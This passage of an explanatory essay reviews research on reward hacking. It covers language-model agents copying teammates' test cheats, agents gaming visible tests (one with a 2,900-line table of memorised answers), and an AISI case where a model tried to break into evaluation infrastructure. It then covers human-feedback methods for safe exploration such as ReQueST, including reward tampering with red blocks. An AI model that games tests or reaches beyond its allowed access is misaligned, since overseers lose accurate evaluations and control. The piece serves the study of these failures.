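| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

A warning from an honest agent helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Despite the warning, 82% still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid points to another 2026 study, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

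These experiments show that gaming persists in current models, but they don't test the forecast, because about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on the same model and the experiments didn't vary its capability. A single gaming rate is also weak evidence about a model, since the same weights produced rates from 4% to 94%. Prompts matter about as much. In *ImpossibleBench*, the source of Vaid's problems, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cut GPT-5's cheating on one set from over 90% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

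That makes comparisons between models hard to interpret, and their results also conflict. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on realistic software tasks, with GPT-5, the best performer, cheating on 54% of one set. Yet newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks with no exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited the tests 13.9% of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained with RL to make R1-Zero. It treats the difference as suggestive evidence about training, but draws no conclusion about scale from comparisons across models, because prompts, architecture and tasks differ too.

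*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained under the same reward to answer questions about images. The larger models gamed the reward less, which goes against a simple reading of the forecast. But they still gamed it. When the reward checked only the outcome, RL left even the 32-billion-parameter model worse than its starting point in 54.9% of comparisons.

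*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests used the features together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, and the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. But the gap between visible and hidden scores also includes honest mistakes, so it may overstate how much weaker models game the tests.

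The forecast could still hold in practice, because the same study found that the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and people give stronger models bigger jobs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly found that most models cheated more on harder versions of puzzles such as Wordle. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time on a fixed set of problems, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that gaming had only moved to harder tasks.

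Evidence from the newest models is mixed. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a large change within six months would be odd if capability alone determined how often models cheat, and it fits better with the idea that training does.

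The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same view from its cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI's researchers worry less about how often models cheat than about the damage, because a more capable model can find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm. In one case, the researchers accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It might have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

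## Letting people show an agent what is wanted and what is dangerous

People can only judge the behaviour they see. If an agent never lands a spacecraft, nobody can choose a clip of a landing. If it has to fall off a cliff before anyone can mark the fall as bad, the feedback comes too late. Rahtz is first author of a paper on each problem. The 2019 paper describes a way for a person to steer an agent towards useful behaviour, and the 2022 paper describes a way to teach an agent about danger inside a learned simulator.

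### Building a task out of skills

In the computer game Lunar Lander, the player rotates a spacecraft and fires its engine to set it down gently between two flags. People struggle to demonstrate this well, because flying sideways requires tilting the craft, and it is easy to tilt too far. In the 2019 paper, Rahtz and colleagues therefore had the person build easier controls first.

In Lunar Lander, the person watches videos of the craft moving at random and marks frames that show something useful, such as the craft being level and nearly still. A network learns to recognise that situation from about 400 marked frames, and RL then trains a policy to reach it and stay there. The person can use this skill in later demonstrations. Lunar Lander needed four skills: stabilise, fly left, fly right, and drop with the engines off. The stabilising policy sometimes drifted sideways, so the researchers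 collected examples of drifting and used them to train the policies for flying left and right.

To demonstrate a landing, the person watches short videos of what each skill would do from the current position and picks the best one. The next set of videos starts where the chosen one ended. Each pick also compares the chosen video with every rejected one, so the researchers could train a reward model on these comparisons, as in the 2017 method.

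After eight demonstrated episodes, which took about 15 minutes of a person's time, and another 90 minutes of training, the agent landed successfully in over 90% of episodes. With the same 15 minutes of human time, the 2017 method produced a successful policy in only one run out of three. In the other two runs, the craft learned to hover because it never produced clips that the person could have used to show a preference for landing.

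The matched 15 minutes don't include the hour or so it took to define the four skills. The new method therefore used about five times as much human time in total, and Rahtz and colleagues didn't test what the 2017 method could do with the extra hour. They also ran only three seeds per method. If the two methods were equally reliable and four of the six runs succeeded, all three of the new method's runs would succeed by luck one time in five. That is thin evidence, given the instability Rahtz had met in 2018. The explanation for the hovering is more convincing than the number of successful runs, since more comparisons between hovering clips would not obviously convey a preference for landing.

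The previews also depend on being able to run the game several times from the same position. Doing this for a real spacecraft would require a simulator.

### Learning about danger without entering it

Safe exploration means learning which states are dangerous without entering them, which ordinary RL can't do. In *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a blog summary of the 2022 paper, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would have to drive off a cliff to learn to avoid doing so.

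They tested ReQueST, a method Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). ReQueST first trains a dynamics model, a learned simulator that predicts what the agent will see after given actions. It then generates clips in this simulator for a person to judge, and trains a reward model on the judgments. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

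Most random clips teach the reward model very little, so ReQueST searches for a clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

Here J scores how informative the clip would be, p is how likely the behaviour is according to the learned models, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is zero, the search can produce clips that make no sense to a person. If it is very high, the clips show only ordinary behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, which favour clips on which several reward models disagree, clips with high predicted reward, clips with low predicted reward, and clips unlike any the person has already judged. The high-reward clips are meant to catch specification gaming early. If the reward model wrongly gives a behaviour high reward, the person sees that behaviour and can correct the model before the agent does it for real.

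In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a flat 2D space to a goal. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during the test. Agents trained with earlier methods went straight to the goal in training, never learned about the trap, and failed in 75% of test episodes. The ReQueST agent never entered the trap. But a program stood in for the user, and the recordings for the simulator came from random movement, which could itself be dangerous outside a game. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the method, suggested 3D environments as a next step.

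### The apple experiments

In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues took that step and used real people for all the data. Their agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the first version of the task the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. Training went as follows:

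1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, 160 hours in total. Their instructions were to go everywhere and try everything, but not to fall off.
2. The dynamics model trained on their 15,000 recordings, learning to predict future images from past images and actions.
3. The program generated 500 clips from random actions in this simulator, and a contractor drew a reward sketch for each one. A reward sketch is a curve, drawn with the mouse, whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. It rises towards 1 as the agent approaches an apple and drops to −1 near the edge. The reward model learned to predict the height of the curve from a single image.
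4. The program then searched for 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward. A contractor sketched these too, which brought the sketching to 10 hours, and the reward model trained again.
5. In the real environment (itself a computer game here), the agent simulates 128 random plans of 100 actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first 50 actions and plans again.

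The sketches mattered a lot because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors only labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model had just those few examples of success to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. A sketch is informative even when the agent only walks towards an apple.

ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than R2D2, a standard RL algorithm, depending on the size of the arena. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes by the contractors, so more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. But the ReQueST agent performed worse, eating about two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

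The researchers also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the simulator and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before, so scenes near the edge were apparently enough for it to learn to avoid falling.

R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because its only protection against danger is a penalty of −1 for falling. Rahtz and colleagues wrote that a comparison with RL under learned safety constraints would be invaluable. They ran ReQueST 15 times in each arena with different seeds for the reward model and the planning, but trained only one main dynamics model per arena, so the spread of results doesn't show how much they depend on that particular model. Planning was also slow, taking 50 machines about 15 minutes to get through an episode that lasts about 15 seconds for a human player.

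### The red blocks

The second version of the task tests reward tampering. The standard agent receives its reward through the distance between two red blocks. A distance of about one metre means a reward of 0, and the environment moves one block further away to give a higher reward. But the agent can also push the blocks, and if it moves the one that should stay still, the reward is wrong for the rest of the episode.

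The standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as it could. This fixed its reward at a high level, so eating an apple no longer changed the reward, and the agent barely did the task. ReQueST was the only method that still collected apples, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the smaller arenas, where the blocks are hard to avoid.

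This is a weaker test of resistance to tampering than it may seem. The ReQueST agent gets its reward from the reward model, not from the blocks, so it gains nothing by pushing them. It treats the blocks as another hazard that the contractors marked as bad. Moving the source of reward out of the agent's reach is an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do if it could reach the reward model too.

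### What the sketches left out

The contractors' sketches misspecified the reward. They gave the most reward for being right next to an apple and none once it had disappeared, so the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stand there. The reward model couldn't correct this by itself because it judged one image at a time, and a single image doesn't show whether an apple was there a moment ago.

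The researchers fixed this with a hand-written bonus of +100, which the agent got whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as should happen when an apple disappears. But the agent sometimes got the bonus another way, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the apple left its view, and then turning back to do it again. The boat that circled the same green blocks in Coast Runners used a similar strategy.

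The bonus is also very large compared with the sketches. With the planner's discount factor of 0.99, staying beside an apple at the maximum reward of 1 for all 100 steps of a plan is worth

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 63

A bonus that arrives after 40 steps is still worth 100 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67, so the agent should eat the apple. But if the reward model follows the sketches, it can't predict less than about −1 per step, so the worst possible penalty over a whole plan is also about 63, and an early bonus outweighs it. The contractors' instructions ranked avoiding danger above eating apples, but the bonus could reverse that order whenever an apple was hard to reach safely. This may have contributed to the contacts with the red blocks, which were on the way to the apples.

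### How general is the solution?

Rahtz and colleagues called ReQueST "plausibly a general-purpose solution" to one version of safe exploration, in which the agent learns what is safe from people rather than from a formula. Their experiments support a narrower claim, since all took place in one kind of small arena with easily visible hazards. They list three assumptions behind the method: enough safe human data, some nearly unsafe states to learn from, and dangers that people can recognise. Work from 2025 and 2026 partly relaxes each assumption.

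Most of the human data went into the simulator. The agent stopped improving after about 250 sketches, but even a simulator trained on 100,000 recordings showed apples flickering in and out of existence. For a task like flying a helicopter, there may not be enough experts to make the recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a simulator that can learn mostly from plain video and needs only a small amount of footage with the player's actions recorded. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. Agents might therefore be able to learn from ordinary videos of people at work, although Hafner and colleagues leave general web video for future work. Dreamer 4 also learned its rewards from the dataset, so the experiment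 doesn't test whether people could teach an agent about danger this way.

The second assumption fails when there is nothing between safe and unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues gave the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, and suggested recording with plastic cups instead. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms, taking all its examples of collisions from a conventional simulator and using only collision-free demonstrations from the real robot. Across five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 76% of attempts, and in 70% of attempts it did so without a collision, though the number of trials was modest. But this approach requires a conventional simulator that can label collisions, and ReQueST was designed for tasks that don't have one.

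Another option is to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show why this might be necessary in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. When a car in their learned simulator drove into a hazard that was missing from the training data, the simulator made it jump to a safe place, so the dangerous route looked safe. They therefore train several predictors and block actions on which the predictors disagree too much. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling.

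| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Blocks known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Blocks unfamiliar actions, trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Blocks both | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Examples of failure clearly helped here, while removing them made no difference on the cliff. This is probably because people can see an edge coming and mark it as bad in advance, but a stack of blocks can topple suddenly, like the cup. However, the table shows that, compared with the filter trained only on successes, the full filter mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts rather than successes.

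This approach also relaxes the third assumption, because the filter can block an unfamiliar danger without anyone recognising it. It helps less with dangers that look ordinary. Rahtz and colleagues were particularly concerned about future AI systems that tamper with their reward in ways people can't detect, and thought dealing with this would need better methods for helping people supervise AI.

The closest successor to ReQueST depends even more on people's judgment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person play a racing game inside the learned simulator instead of searching for informative clips. Crashes there do no harm. Playing took five minutes, while ReQueST's search kept the person waiting for about four hours in total. The person then sees pairs of clips, says whether each clip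 is safe, and chooses between them. If only one clip is safe, the reward model is trained towards a probability of 1 that the person prefers that clip. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is only 0.75.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two clips' total rewards. With a target of 1, training keeps widening the gap without limit. Safety therefore counts for more than speed, an order that the +100 bonus could reverse. When Kazantzidis and colleagues included the safety questions, the car drove on the grass significantly less than it did without them, but it also covered less of the track.

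The method still worked well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but it broke down when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. It also needs recordings that include past failures or some controlled unsafe behaviour. The researchers count no unsafe events in training, but they made the recordings themselves and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose while doing so.

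A good enough simulator would also let people check an agent before using it. In 2022 this wasn't yet possible, because the simulator didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the real environment, and admitted that nobody could do this in a real-world task. With a physical robot, such tuning could cause the accidents that ReQueST is supposed to prevent.

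Simulators have improved since. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes safety tests of robot policies inside a video-generation model. In one, a simulated robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. The researchers recreated such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour there too. Such tests can find real dangers, but passing them is less reassuring because, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.
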